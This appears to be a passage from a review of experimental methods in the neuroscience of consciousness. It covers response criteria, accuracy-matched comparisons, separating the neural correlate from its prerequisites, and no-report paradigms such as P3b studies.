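A yes/no question is quick and sorts trials directly into seen and unseen, but it has no separate answer for a faint or partial experience. Many researchers therefore prefer the Perceptual Awareness Scale, whose four answers are "no experience", "brief glimpse", "almost clear experience" and "clear experience". The extra answers matter in research on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to V1 deny seeing a stimulus but can still identify it more often than chance. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a review, describes studies in which blindsight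 seemed to disappear when patients used a graded scale. Some patients may have had weak experiences that they were unwilling to call seeing.

A graded scale replaces one criterion with three, each of which can shift. In a second experiment, Fahrenfort and colleagues gave 26 people the awareness scale and told them to report only what they experienced, regardless of the feedback. Penalties still shifted every level of the scale. When any answer above "no experience" was counted as seen, the average c went from −0.59 to 0.60. The effect on the classifiers appeared mainly in the seen trials, whereas in the first experiment it had appeared in the unseen ones. Neither experiment clearly showed the rise in both seen and unseen trials that the first simulation had predicted. Fahrenfort and colleagues attribute the switch to the lower sensitivity in the second experiment, and further simulations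 support this explanation.

Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, objected that punishing answers would distort almost any psychological test. For example, people fined for extraverted answers would seem introverted. They also thought that one instruction, to press 0 only if "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, turned the scale into a measure of confidence. In their view, nearly all contrasts between clearer and less clear experiences still hold, because a criterion shift changes how large a difference is but seldom whether there is one.

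Fahrenfort and colleagues replied, in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025), that their feedback was truthful and that criteria also shift without penalties, for example when targets become more common. Sandberg and Overgaard are right that the experiments don't show how large the problem is in ordinary use. But to separate a correlate from its consequences, researchers must do more than show that a difference exists. They compare the sizes of differences at several times and places, and the criterion alters those sizes.

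Researchers can ask participants how confident they are that their answer was correct, instead of asking them to describe their experience. Many participants find this easier to understand, and their ratings usually rise and fall with reports of awareness. Researchers can also measure how well confidence tracks accuracy in a way that doesn't depend on how cautious a person is. But a person can be confident in a hunch. Morales, Odegaard and Maniscalco, in *The Neural Substrates of Conscious Perception without Performance Confounds*, note that some blindsight patients can judge better than chance whether their answers about stimuli in their blind field are correct.

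Forced-choice accuracy does not depend on participants' willingness to say "seen". They must choose between options, such as left and right tilt, and the experimenter counts the stimulus as unseen only if they do no better than chance. This guards well against mistaking weak experience for none, but it counts blindsight patients as conscious of whatever they can identify, which is the point in dispute. The choice of measure also affects the neural results. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* describes activity in object-, face- and place-selective areas that predicted how well people discriminated pictures they had reported as invisible. Those who trust reports can call this unconscious perception, while those who trust accuracy can reply that the pictures were not really invisible.

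Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, combined the two approaches. Each trial had two intervals, only one of which contained a tilted patch. Participants judged the tilt in both and bet on the judgement they thought more likely to be right. Because participants compared one interval with the other, they didn't need a criterion for "seen". Their bets were close to the best possible given their accuracy, and there was no sign of accurate performance without awareness. However, Berger and Mylopoulos, in *Default Hypotheses in the Study of Perception*, argue that people might base their bets on conscious hunches about stimuli they had perceived unconsciously.

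Catch trials are useful with any of these measures because they provide the false-alarm rate. They locate the criterion relative to the internal signal, but not relative to the boundary of experience, which no current measure locates independently. An experimenter who combines a graded scale, a forced choice and enough catch trials can still check whether two conditions differ in sensitivity, criterion or both.

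### Equal accuracy, unequal awareness

People usually identify a stimulus more accurately on seen trials than on unseen ones, because a strong signal helps them both to identify the stimulus and to notice it. Comparing seen and unseen trials can therefore pick out the neural basis of accurate perception, whether or not that perception is conscious.

Lau and Passingham (2006), in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, looked for conditions in which accuracy was the same but reported awareness differed. They briefly showed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask that fitted closely around its outline. With this kind of mask, accuracy first falls and then rises as the delay between target and mask grows, so a short delay and a long one can give equal accuracy. Participants said which shape had appeared, then whether they had seen it or guessed.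 At delays of 33 and 100 milliseconds they were about equally accurate, but they said "seen" more often at 100.

In fMRI, only the middle of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe, was more active at the longer delay. According to extracts from the paper in Bownds (2006), *Brain correlates of visual consciousness*, correct trials produced more activity than incorrect ones across parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes, in a pattern much like the one earlier studies had linked to consciousness. Parietal activity did not differ between the two delays. Lau and Passingham concluded that some of the parietal activity in earlier contrasts may have reflected accuracy.

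This is a good reason to distrust contrasts that ignore accuracy, but a weaker reason to place the correlate in the prefrontal cortex. "Seen" reports differed by only about 10 per cent between the two delays (Morales, Chiang and Lau, 2015, *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*). The delays also differed physically, and people may have used different evidence at each.

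*Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking* (Jannati and Di Lollo, 2012) developed this last objection. At the short delay, target and mask fuse into a single image, in which four small black triangles reveal the shape. At the long delay, people can see the shape itself. They might therefore be equally accurate at both delays but more willing to say "seen" at the long one. Jannati and Di Lollo reproduced the original pattern of reports with 30 participants, then had 22 people find a missing dot, a task that relied on the same evidence at every delay. In this second task, reported awareness was the same wherever accuracy was the same.

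They also told another group to press a button "if you think that you saw the target" instead of "if you actually saw the target". Reports of seeing rose sharply, while accuracy stayed about the same. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the original experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight* and found that the difference in awareness disappeared when they used measures free of response bias. The prefrontal activity may therefore reflect how people decided what to say, although Jannati and Di Lollo accept that awareness could in principle differ when accuracy is equal.

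Trials with equal accuracy can still differ in how the brain processes the stimulus. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* reports different neural mechanisms for masking and the attentional blink, even though the mask was adjusted to reduce accuracy as much as the blink did. Matching accuracy may also remove part of the effect researchers want to study, if conscious experience itself makes people more accurate, as global workspace theory suggests.

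### Sorting after the fact

An easier way to match accuracy is to compare seen and unseen trials using only those with correct answers. Lamy, Salti and Bar-Haim did this in 2009 with a target that appeared in one of four positions. The seen trials had a larger P3, the family of late positive voltages that includes the P3b. Blind guesses would be right a quarter of the time, so the researchers also estimated the contribution of lucky guesses, assuming that brain activity on a lucky guess looks like activity on an unseen trial with a wrong answer. The P3 difference remained after they subtracted this contribution.

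Morales and colleagues objected that this correction treats each target as either fully processed or not processed at all. In signal detection theory the internal signal varies in strength, so it can be stronger on seen trials than on unseen ones even if every answer in both groups is correct. People also sometimes reported seeing the target but gave the wrong location (11 per cent with short exposures and 3.9 per cent with long ones), which the all-or-nothing model can't easily explain. In a simulation of 10,000 trials, the correction left most of the unwanted difference in place. Morales and colleagues suggest scaling up the activity on unseen trials before subtracting it, but this works only if brain activity rises in proportion to the internal signal.

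Random error is another problem. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, simulated 200 people with a score for awareness and a score for performance, such as how much a hidden word speeds up a response. The scores had a correlation of 0.28, and the average performance score was 101. Shanks then kept only the people whose awareness score was zero or below, as a researcher looking for unconscious processing might. Their average performance score was still 64.

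Statistics alone would produce this result, even though it would look like unconscious processing. Every score depends partly on luck, and people selected for low awareness scores tend to have had bad luck on that test. That luck does not carry over to the performance measure, so their performance lies closer to the average. Measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected performance score is the awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two. A group 1.3 below average in awareness should therefore be only about 0.36 below average in performance.

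The same thing happens when researchers sort individual trials by a noisy report. Some trials in which the observer saw the stimulus are misclassified as unseen, and their brain activity looks like processing without consciousness. Subtracting activity in the unseen trials from activity in the seen trials then removes part of the correlate, even if the observer's criterion was neither strict nor lax.

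## Separating the correlate from what comes before it

Even if researchers sorted every trial correctly, prerequisites such as attention would still differ between seen and unseen trials. Running more trials would measure the overall difference more precisely, but wouldn't separate the prerequisites from the correlate.

Aru and colleagues proposed varying how the stimulus becomes visible. A person may see a letter because it is strong, because they know which letter to expect, or because they are attending to the right place. Each route should have its own prerequisites, but the correlate of seeing the letter should be the same in all of them.

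### Comparing routes to awareness

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find at least two ways of making the same stimulus visible, such as strengthening it and telling people what to expect.
2. Adjust the conditions until people see it equally often on each route, ideally on about half of the trials.
3. For each route separately, subtract the average brain activity on unseen trials from the average on seen trials.
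4. Keep the differences that appear on every route as candidates for the correlate, and set aside those that appear on only some.

For two routes, the differences can be written as:

D₁ = P₁ + C + K

D₂ = P₂ + C + K

Here C is the correlate itself, K is the consequences of seeing, and P₁ and P₂ are the prerequisites on each route. If P₁ and P₂ involve different brain activity, the two differences share only C + K. The consequences therefore remain mixed with the correlate, unless the researcher finds a way to vary them too.

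Brain stimulation could also help separate the correlate from its prerequisites. According to Aru and colleagues, Abrahamyan and colleagues found in 2011 that a weak magnetic pulse over the visual cortex made a faint stimulus easier to see when the pulse came 100 to 120 milliseconds after the stimulus. A difference between seen and unseen trials that occurs both with such a pulse and with expectation is a better candidate for the correlate than one that occurs with only one of them. Few researchers have used this strategy, and Stockart and colleagues note that the field has studied prerequisites less than consequences.

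### Expectation as a second route

*The Role of Previous Experience in Conscious Perception* (Schwiedrzik, 2011) reprints the experiment that Aru and colleagues used as their main example, which Melloni, Schwiedrzik and others had published the same year. Sixteen people looked for a letter, number or symbol hidden in random dots, with each picture shown for half a second. Over a sequence of 11 trials, the same target became steadily clearer until the sixth trial and then steadily fainter. People had to recognise the target from the dots alone while it was getting clearer, but they already knew what it was by the time it began to fade.

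After each picture, people rated what they had seen on the four-point Perceptual Awareness Scale. Melloni and colleagues counted the top two ratings as seen. People saw the target on 59 per cent of trials when the pictures were getting fainter and 42 per cent when they were getting clearer. The researchers could therefore match visibility across different levels of clarity. People saw the fourth of the six levels on 53 per cent of trials when clarity was rising, and the fainter third level on 54 per cent when it was falling.

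Knowing the target might only have made people readier to say they had seen it. To check, the researchers showed ten other people fading sequences in which an unexpected target sometimes replaced the expected one. A general readiness to say "seen" should have raised the ratings of the unexpected targets too, but people rated them no higher than targets in unpredictable sequences. This is a good control, though it would not detect a narrower bias in which people say "seen" only when the dots seem to fit the shape they expect.

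The table gives the EEG differences between seen and unseen trials at the two matched levels. The names P1 to P3 refer to successive peaks in the recording, where P means positive voltage and N means negative.

| Component | Time after the picture appeared | Target not yet known | Target already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 110–130 ms | Larger when seen | No reliable difference |
| N1 | 130–150 ms | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
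| P2 | 180–270 ms | Smaller when seen | Smaller when seen |
| P3 | 300–500 ms | Larger when seen | No reliable difference |

The early difference, at P1, disappeared when expectation helped people see the target. Aru and colleagues concluded that it reflects a prerequisite, and that the same is probably true of the difference near 100 milliseconds that Pins and ffytche reported.

The late difference, at P3, also disappeared. Here the experiment had varied a consequence of seeing the target. On the way up, people who recognised the target had to store it in working memory, the short-term store that keeps information ready for use. On the way down, it was already stored. All but the faintest pictures then produced a P3 of about the same size, although people saw some of them far more often than others. This is hard to explain if the P3 is the correlate of seeing, but makes sense if the P3 reflects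 memory being updated.

Only the P2 difference remained. It resembles the VAN in timing and location, and also in direction, because a smaller positive voltage is a more negative one. Melloni and colleagues also tested directly whether the sizes of the P1 and P3 differences changed between the two matched levels. Both did, so these results are more than narrow failures to reach significance.

The case for the P2 is still weaker than the table suggests. Nine of the participants also did a version in which the target changed on every trial, so they could never know what was coming. In that version, only the P3 jumped at the point where targets became visible, while the P2 changed more gradually as the picture became clearer. Melloni and colleagues accepted that the P3 follows visibility more closely when people have no expectations. The unseen trials also included trials that people rated as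 a "brief glimpse", so the P2 may relate more to recognising a target than to experiencing anything at all.

Other experiments support a correlate that starts at about 200 milliseconds. Aru and colleagues cite a review by Pitts and Britz of binocular rivalry experiments in which the images went off and came back on. Pitts and Britz placed the main candidate for a correlate at 200 to 300 milliseconds, with probable prerequisites earlier and further processing later. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* reports an experiment designed to minimise processing after perception. From about 190 milliseconds, people who were aware of the stimulus showed a more negative voltage at the back of the head than people who were unaware of it. People aware of low-level content and people aware of high-level content both showed this difference, but it was more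 widespread in the second group.

### Why the timing changed

Melloni and colleagues also concluded that the activity most closely tied to visibility comes at about 200 milliseconds when people know what to expect and at about 300 when they don't. According to the Max Planck Society's statement on the experiment, *Expectations speed up conscious perception*, this is because comparing a picture with an expectation takes less time than working out from scratch what it shows.

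An expectation could make a letter visible sooner by giving the brain a head start or by helping it gather evidence faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter becomes visible once the brain has gathered 30 units of evidence, and that it normally gathers one unit every 10 milliseconds. The letter then becomes visible after 300 milliseconds. If an expectation supplies the first 10 units, the remaining 20 take 200 milliseconds. If it instead speeds up gathering to 1.5 units every 10 milliseconds, all 30 units also take 200 milliseconds. Timing alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a head start would also make people more likely to see the expected letter when it is absent, while faster gathering wouldn't necessarily do so.

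This conclusion fits poorly with treating the P2 as the correlate. The P2 is a candidate because it differed at the same time on both routes, but if the correlate moves from 200 to 300 milliseconds, researchers who compare activity within fixed time windows will reject it. They would have to look for the same pattern of activity at different times, which requires some idea of what the pattern is.

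### Brain rhythms before the stimulus

Any difference that exists before the stimulus appears must be a prerequisite, so researchers can study prerequisites by looking at this period. Most of this research is on alpha rhythms, brain waves of roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second that are strongest at the back of the head. Their power is the strength of the waves, and their phase is the point they have reached in the cycle at a given moment, such as a peak or a trough.

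In *The Phase of Ongoing Oscillations Mediates the Causal Relation between Brain Excitation*, Dugué, Marque and VanRullen (2011) applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses magnetic pulses to excite the brain through the skull, to people's visual cortex. These pulses can make people see a brief flash, called a phosphene. The same pulse produces a phosphene only some of the time, and because it bypasses the eye, this variation must arise in the brain. According to Aru and colleagues, people were 15 per cent more likely to report a phosphene at the best alpha phase than at the opposite phase, and this relationship held over about 400 milliseconds before the pulse.

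A change in how often people report a flash can reflect a change in their sensitivity, their criterion or both. Most later work on alpha phase can't separate the two either, because it measured only how often people detected a stimulus that was always present. Pilipenko, McGowan and Samaha (2026) separated them in *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*. They showed six people more than 6,000 pictures each, half with a faint pattern hidden in noise and half with noise alone. Alpha phase in the last 220 milliseconds before the picture predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. At the best phase, people had more hits and fewer false alarms. They also responded more consistently when the same picture came up twice, which suggests that their internal signals were less noisy.

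The effect was small. Sensitivity (d′) averaged 1.54 and varied by about 0.21 between the best and worst phases, which for an observer with a neutral criterion is the difference between about 79 and 76 per cent correct. Only three of the six people showed the effect individually, and Pilipenko and colleagues list seven earlier studies that found no relationship between phase and detection. *The Effect of the Peristimulus α Phase on Visual Perception* describes an experiment that timed each target to one of four phases as the rhythm unfolded, instead of sorting trials by phase afterwards. The overall detection rate did not differ significantly between the phases.

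The evidence on alpha power points more towards how people judge what they see. People usually detect fewer stimuli when alpha power is high. But in *Prestimulus EEG Power Predicts Conscious Awareness But Not Objective Visual Performance*, low power across many rhythms, including alpha, predicted higher awareness ratings but not accuracy. Pilipenko and colleagues found that alpha power predicted only confidence. In *Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making*, strong alpha activity in a network for sensation and movement made people more cautious about reporting a stimulus.

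If alpha power shifts only the criterion, it is a prerequisite for saying "seen" rather than for seeing. The awareness ratings don't show whether this is the case, since people's experience might become clearer without their answers becoming more accurate. The direction of the effect also depends on the task. *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception* reports lower alpha power before people saw simple stimuli, but higher power before they recognised complex ones. Researchers therefore can't use the same correction for alpha power in every experiment.

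Prerequisites aren't always local. In *Beyond the Simple Contrastive Analysis*, Aru and Bachmann (2015) cited a review by Ruhnau and colleagues of evidence that prerequisites depend on fluctuations across large networks. They inferred that communication between distant brain areas isn't enough to identify the correlate, because it also occurs in processes that only prepare for perception.

### Attention as a route, and as a cause of failure

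Aru and colleagues suggested attention as the natural factor to study alongside expectation, and pointed to a 2008 experiment by Wyart and Tallon-Baudry. It used MEG to record brain activity while people directed their attention towards or away from faint stimuli, which they saw about half the time. Attended and unattended stimuli could therefore each be seen or unseen. Seen stimuli produced stronger activity over the visual cortex in the middle of the gamma range, which covers rhythms from about 30 to 150 cycles per second, whether or not people were attending to them. Attention changed activity at higher gamma frequencies, whether or not people saw the stimulus.

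This is close to what the procedure aims for, since one difference goes with seeing regardless of attention and the other with attention regardless of seeing. It does not show that gamma activity in general is the correlate, and Aru and Bachmann cite recordings from inside the brain in which local gamma responses increased while the stimulus was suppressed from consciousness. The middle band could still be a candidate, but it would also have to appear when people see a stimulus because of an expectation.

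Attention and expectation make a particularly useful pair because attention tends to strengthen sensory responses, while expectation tends to weaken them. Aru and colleagues therefore argued that activity that rises with attention and falls with expectation is unlikely to be the correlate, if people's experience and accuracy are the same in both cases.

Researchers can also compare different reasons for failing to see. In *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, Noorman, Stein and colleagues showed 30 people a rapid stream of images containing two targets. Each target was made of black shapes like Pac-Men, which create the illusion of a triangle when their mouths line up. People reported whether each target contained the triangle. The researchers made the second target harder to see by masking it or by showing it 200 to 300 milliseconds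 after the first, which caused an attentional blink. They adjusted the mask until accuracy was the same in both conditions, and people were also equally good at judging whether their answers were right.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell from the EEG what the second target looked like, and compared their success at three stages:

- At 75 to 95 milliseconds, the classifiers could tell where the target was light and dark. Masking impaired this only slightly, and the blink had no reliable effect.
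- At 200 to 250 milliseconds, activity at the back of the head indicated whether the triangle was present. Both masking and the blink weakened this information, but masking weakened it more.
- At 375 to 475 milliseconds, a more widespread pattern also carried information about the triangle. Masking and the blink weakened it equally, in line with people's equal performance.

If equal performance means equal awareness, the activity at 200 to 250 milliseconds can't be the whole correlate, because it differed between conditions in which awareness was the same. The later activity, which overlaps in time with the P3, is then the better candidate. Melloni and colleagues' results instead support the earlier activity, because the difference near 200 milliseconds remained while the P3 difference disappeared.

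Melloni and colleagues compared seen with unseen trials, while Noorman and colleagues measured how much information the EEG contained about a triangle. Noorman and colleagues' participants had to keep an answer about the triangle in mind until the end of every trial, so the later activity may be related to memory or the decision. Their experience might also have differed between conditions even though their performance was equal. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access could argue that they experienced more of the triangle during the attentional blink than behind the mask but could not use the extra experience to answer. The result is good evidence that masking and inattention interrupt processing at different stages, but weaker evidence about which stage is the correlate.

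### A gate in the thalamus

A process that seems to let stimuli into consciousness is harder to classify. In *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025) recorded simultaneously from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex while patients did a visual task. Activity related to awareness appeared earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, clusters of cells deep inside the thalamus, than in the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* adds that the thalamus and prefrontal cortex became synchronised as conscious perception began. Fang and colleagues concluded that the intralaminar and medial nuclei act as a gate that drives prefrontal activity.

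If the thalamus acts as a gate, its activity seems to be a prerequisite for conscious experience rather than part of it. Some evidence supports this. In *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex*, Griffiths, Zaehle and colleagues recorded from six patients and found that these interactions precede visual perception. Thalamic activity that occurs before a stimulus arrives can't be part of experiencing that stimulus.

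The activity that Fang and colleagues recorded during perception is harder to interpret. By the definition of the NCC, it belongs to the correlate if the rest of the brain activity on a seen trial would not be sufficient for the experience. One can imagine reproducing the cortical activity of someone who sees a face while keeping these thalamic nuclei silent. If the person still saw the face, the thalamic activity would be only a prerequisite, but if they saw nothing, it would be part of the correlate.

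Even then, it might not be part of the core NCC, the part that distinguishes one experience from another. If the gate opens the same way for a face and a house, its activity carries no information about which one the person sees. It would then belong to the total NCC, as activity that must continue throughout the experience but doesn't determine its content. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' suggestion, reported in PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, that the thalamus may start the process while the cortex elaborates the content.

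Two further findings show that the thalamus matters, but not whether it is a prerequisite or part of the correlate. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, recorded a signal in the thalamus that accompanied awareness. They also used eye measurements to infer what people had seen, and found that the networks involved in awareness did not depend on report. This makes it less likely that the thalamus is active only because people are preparing to answer. In *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception revealed by low-intensity focused ultrasound* (2025), ultrasound aimed at a region near the front of the thalamus increased healthy people's sensitivity in recognising faint objects. Changing the thalamus can therefore change perception, but this would be true in either case.

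A more informative experiment would disrupt the gate while someone was already looking at a clearly visible picture. The picture should stay visible if the gate only starts the experience, but disappear if the gate has to stay open. Researchers would also need to record from more of the cortex than Fang and colleagues did, because an unrecorded area might have become active before the thalamus.

### How comparing routes can fail

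Comparing routes would also fail to rule out a gate that opens whenever anything becomes visible. The gate's activity would differ between seen and unseen trials whether people saw the stimulus because of stronger evidence, expectation or attention, so the comparison would not separate it from the correlate, even if it were only a prerequisite. Adding more routes helps only if at least one bypasses the shared prerequisite, which may be hard to arrange. A TMS pulse bypasses the eye, for example, but Dugué and colleagues' results suggest that its effect still depends on the alpha rhythm.

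The comparison can also reject the real correlate if its signal is too weak to detect on one route. If each experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlate, the chance of detecting it on all three independent routes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Requiring a difference to appear on every route protects against false discoveries, but in this example it would reject the real correlate almost half the time.

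Scalp recordings make this worse because they can miss brief activity, small groups of neurons and sources deep in the brain. Stockart and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of recordings inside the skull at 10 to 100 times that of scalp EEG. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing whether the difference between seen and unseen trials changes between routes, as Melloni and colleagues did, instead of noting that it is significant on only one route. Even in their data, a measure of activity across the whole scalp differed briefly between seen and unseen trials at about 300 milliseconds when people already knew the target, although the P3 did not.

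Finally, the procedure assumes that an experience has the same correlate however it arises. But under Chalmers's definition, two separate systems could each be sufficient for the same experience. If one supported seeing a letter from strong evidence and the other supported seeing it with the help of an expectation, their activity might not overlap, and the procedure would reject both. So if two routes have no recorded activity in common, there may be two correlates, the correlate may have occurred at different times, or the recordings may have missed it on one route.

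## Separating the correlate from report and task demands

Some of the consequences that remain after comparing routes to awareness occur only because the experimenter asks a question on every trial. Experimenters can remove them by not asking, provided they have another way to find out what the person saw.

### What a report adds

In a typical masking experiment, a person sees a square on about half of the trials and presses a button on every trial to say whether they saw it. Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, explain that subtracting unseen trials from seen ones doesn't cancel everything to do with responding, even though the person responds on both. On a seen trial, the person keeps the square in working memory and uses that memory to decide what to answer. On an unseen trial, they also make a decision and a movement, but they have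 no square to remember. Pitts and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone who wants to know when a refrigerator light is on but can only check by opening the door.

Delaying the answer separates the correlate of consciousness only from the preparation of a movement. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex* (2024) recorded from electrodes in the brains of six patients as they looked at faint gratings, with answers delayed by 650 milliseconds, as in the study of onset times described earlier. Classifiers distinguished seen from unseen trials using prefrontal activity from about 200 to 300 milliseconds. The patients could not yet have been preparing a particular movement, but they could already have been deciding whether they had seen the grating.

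Reporting can also affect one neural signal and leave another unchanged. *The No-Report Paradigm* (2022), a critical review, describes an experiment in which Wilke and colleagues made a red disc vanish from monkeys' sight by suddenly adding moving dots. Neurons in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, responded much as if the disc had actually been removed, whether or not the monkeys were reporting what they saw. Slower rhythms there, at 9 to 30 cycles per second, weakened only when the monkeys were reporting. According to the review, however, the displays were ambiguous when the monkeys reported, but during passive viewing they either always or never made the disc vanish. The difference in ambiguity could therefore explain the change in the rhythms.

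### Inferring experience without asking

Stockart and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing without reports:

- **Inattentional blindness with later questioning.** The unexpected stimulus appears many times before the experimenter asks about it, and people then repeat the same task.
- **Involuntary eye and pupil responses.** When people watch something drift sideways, their eyes follow it slowly and then jump back, a reflex called optokinetic nystagmus. If each eye sees a different direction of motion, the slow phase follows the direction the person is currently seeing. Changes in pupil size can also help to show whether someone saw a stimulus.
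- **Stimuli of differing strength.** The experimenter shows stimuli around the threshold of perception and assumes that people perceive the stronger ones more often. Because the stimuli differ physically, the result is informative mainly alongside an experiment with reports, in which the stimulus stayed the same.

If a difference in brain activity between seen and unseen trials disappears when people no longer report what they see, researchers usually attribute it to reporting. A difference that remains is still a candidate for the correlate, but it could also be a prerequisite or a consequence that occurs without a report.

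### Frontal activity in binocular rivalry

Earlier fMRI experiments had found frontal and parietal activity when perception switched during binocular rivalry. Frässle and colleagues (2014) tested how much of this activity depended on reporting. They showed one eye a grating that moved left and the other eye a grating that moved right, and confirmed that people's reflexive eye movements reliably predicted the direction they reported. In the active condition, people reported each switch. In the passive condition, they only watched, and the researchers inferred the switches from their eye movements. In both conditions, the researchers subtracted the activity during a replay, in which the images themselves changed.

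*The exclusionary approach to consciousness* describes how rivalry-related frontal activity almost disappeared during passive viewing. It disappeared completely from both sides of the middle frontal gyrus, a ridge on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity reflects introspection and reporting, and doesn't drive the switches in perception.

This comparison is less informative about the correlate of seeing leftward motion. People experience a change from left to right during both rivalry and replay, so subtracting the replay also removes activity that accompanies this experience, in the frontal lobe or elsewhere. The remaining activity reflects whatever rivalry adds, such as the process that causes a switch or the extra work of judging an ambiguous image.

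In *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?*, Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues (2014) warned that researchers who try to exclude consequences may also exclude relevant evidence. In a commentary on that article, Naber and Brascamp (2015) replied that distinguishing more carefully between the concepts involved would help resolve the dispute.

An fMRI comparison of overall activity could also easily miss neural activity that reflects what a person sees. Suppose that half the neurons in a small patch of prefrontal cortex fire 20 times a second for leftward motion and 10 times for rightward motion, and the other half do the opposite. The patch would carry full information about what the person sees, but its average activity would be 15 spikes a second per neuron in both cases.

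Recording from individual neurons avoids this averaging. In *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex*, Kapoor, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022) recorded from prefrontal neurons in macaques during binocular rivalry. The monkeys gave no reports, so the researchers inferred what the animals saw from their reflexive eye movements. The researchers could decode the changes in perception from the neurons' activity, even though the images stayed the same.

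This counts strongly against the view that prefrontal cortex carries information about an experience only when the subject has to report it. But it doesn't show that the information is part of the correlate, because a monkey may also notice a change or attend to it without being asked. Stockart and colleagues add that such studies usually involve only about two animals, which have been trained for a long time with rewards and can't describe their experiences.

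Similar uncertainty affects areas further back in the brain. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes a rivalry experiment by Hesse and Tsao (2020) that presented a face to one of a macaque's eyes and a taco to the other. Each image had its own small cross, which jumped between the corners, and the cross the monkey followed revealed which image it was seeing. The activity of neurons in face-selective parts of the inferior temporal cortex changed with the perceived image, but depended even more on which image was physically present. These areas therefore also represent suppressed images, so activity there does not by itself show what the animal sees.

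### The P3b without a task

The P3b became a leading candidate correlate partly because it closely follows reports. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul and colleagues varied the delay between a target and a mask. As the delay grew, the size of the P3 rose along the same S-shaped curve as the share of trials reported as seen. It also differed between seen and unseen trials with the same delay. We would expect both results if the P3 were the correlate, but also if it reflected a decision that people make only after seeing the target.

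Pitts and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2012 with an inattentional blindness experiment. While people did another task, short lines filled the screen, and some of them occasionally lined up to form a square for 300 milliseconds. After about 10 minutes and more than 200 squares, roughly half the participants said they had not noticed any. Everyone then repeated the same task, and this time they all noticed the squares. In a third phase, the squares became relevant to the task because people had to distinguish them from another shape. They pressed a button only for the other shape, so preparing a movement could not explain the brain's response to the squares.

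A negative voltage at about 160 to 220 milliseconds accompanied the squares in all three phases, even in people who didn't notice them. A second negative voltage, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds, resembled the VAN and appeared only in people who were aware of the squares, including those who noticed them in the first phase without being told. The P3b appeared only in the third phase, so people were aware of the squares in the second phase without producing a P3b.

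*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* objects that people answered only after a block of 600 trials, and had to remember something irrelevant that had happened more than five minutes earlier on average. Some may have seen a few squares and forgotten them, which weakens the claim that people were unaware in the first phase. The objection matters less for the P3b, because many participants said they couldn't avoid noticing the squares in the second phase.

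The phases also came in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Pitts and colleagues avoided this in a 2014 experiment by alternating between tasks. They showed 18 people squares and groups of four red lines for 16 or 300 milliseconds, then masked them with a new pattern of lines. In a test afterwards, participants detected none of the 16-millisecond stimuli and about 98 per cent of the 300-millisecond ones. In some blocks, participants looked for a particular shape, which made the squares relevant, and in others for a particular number of red lines. They pressed a button only for targets, which the researchers left out of the analysis.

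Because the timing of the mask differed, the researchers subtracted the response to random lines shown for the same length of time. The table gives the remaining voltages in microvolts, with a dash where they found no reliable response.

| Signal and stimulus | Seen, relevant | Seen, irrelevant | Unseen, relevant | Unseen, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, squares | −3.19 | −1.58 | – | – |
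| VAN, red lines | −5.77 | −3.56 | – | – |
| P3b, squares | 7.72 | – | – | – |
| P3b, red lines | 8.28 | 1.73 | 1.31 | – |

Squares that people saw but did not need for the task produced no reliable P3b. Red lines produced a small P3b when people saw them but did not need them for the task, and a P3b of similar size when people were looking for them but didn't see them. One of the intracranial studies in Stockart and colleagues' review also found a P3 to letters too faint for the patients to see. This P3 peaked and ended earlier than the P3 to visible letters, and did not appear in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

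An NCC has to be sufficient for an experience but doesn't have to be necessary, so the P3b could still be an NCC even if some experiences occur without it. But the small responses to unseen stimuli show that the P3b isn't sufficient, unless they come from a different process that produces a similar voltage on the scalp.

Cohen, Ortego and colleagues (2020) showed people masked and visible pictures in two conditions, one in which they reported what they had seen and one in which they did not. Visible pictures produced a clear P3b when people reported them and none when they didn't.

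People might have seen the pictures less well when they had no reason to attend to them. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested this objection with a similar design. Participants first counted green rings while striped patches flashed on the screen, and later did a task on the patches. After each part, they adjusted a patch to match the contrast they remembered. The true contrast was always 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they remembered 0.326 on average after counting rings and 0.566 after reporting the patches. When other participants did the reporting task twice, their two answers did not differ reliably, so repetition doesn't explain the gap.

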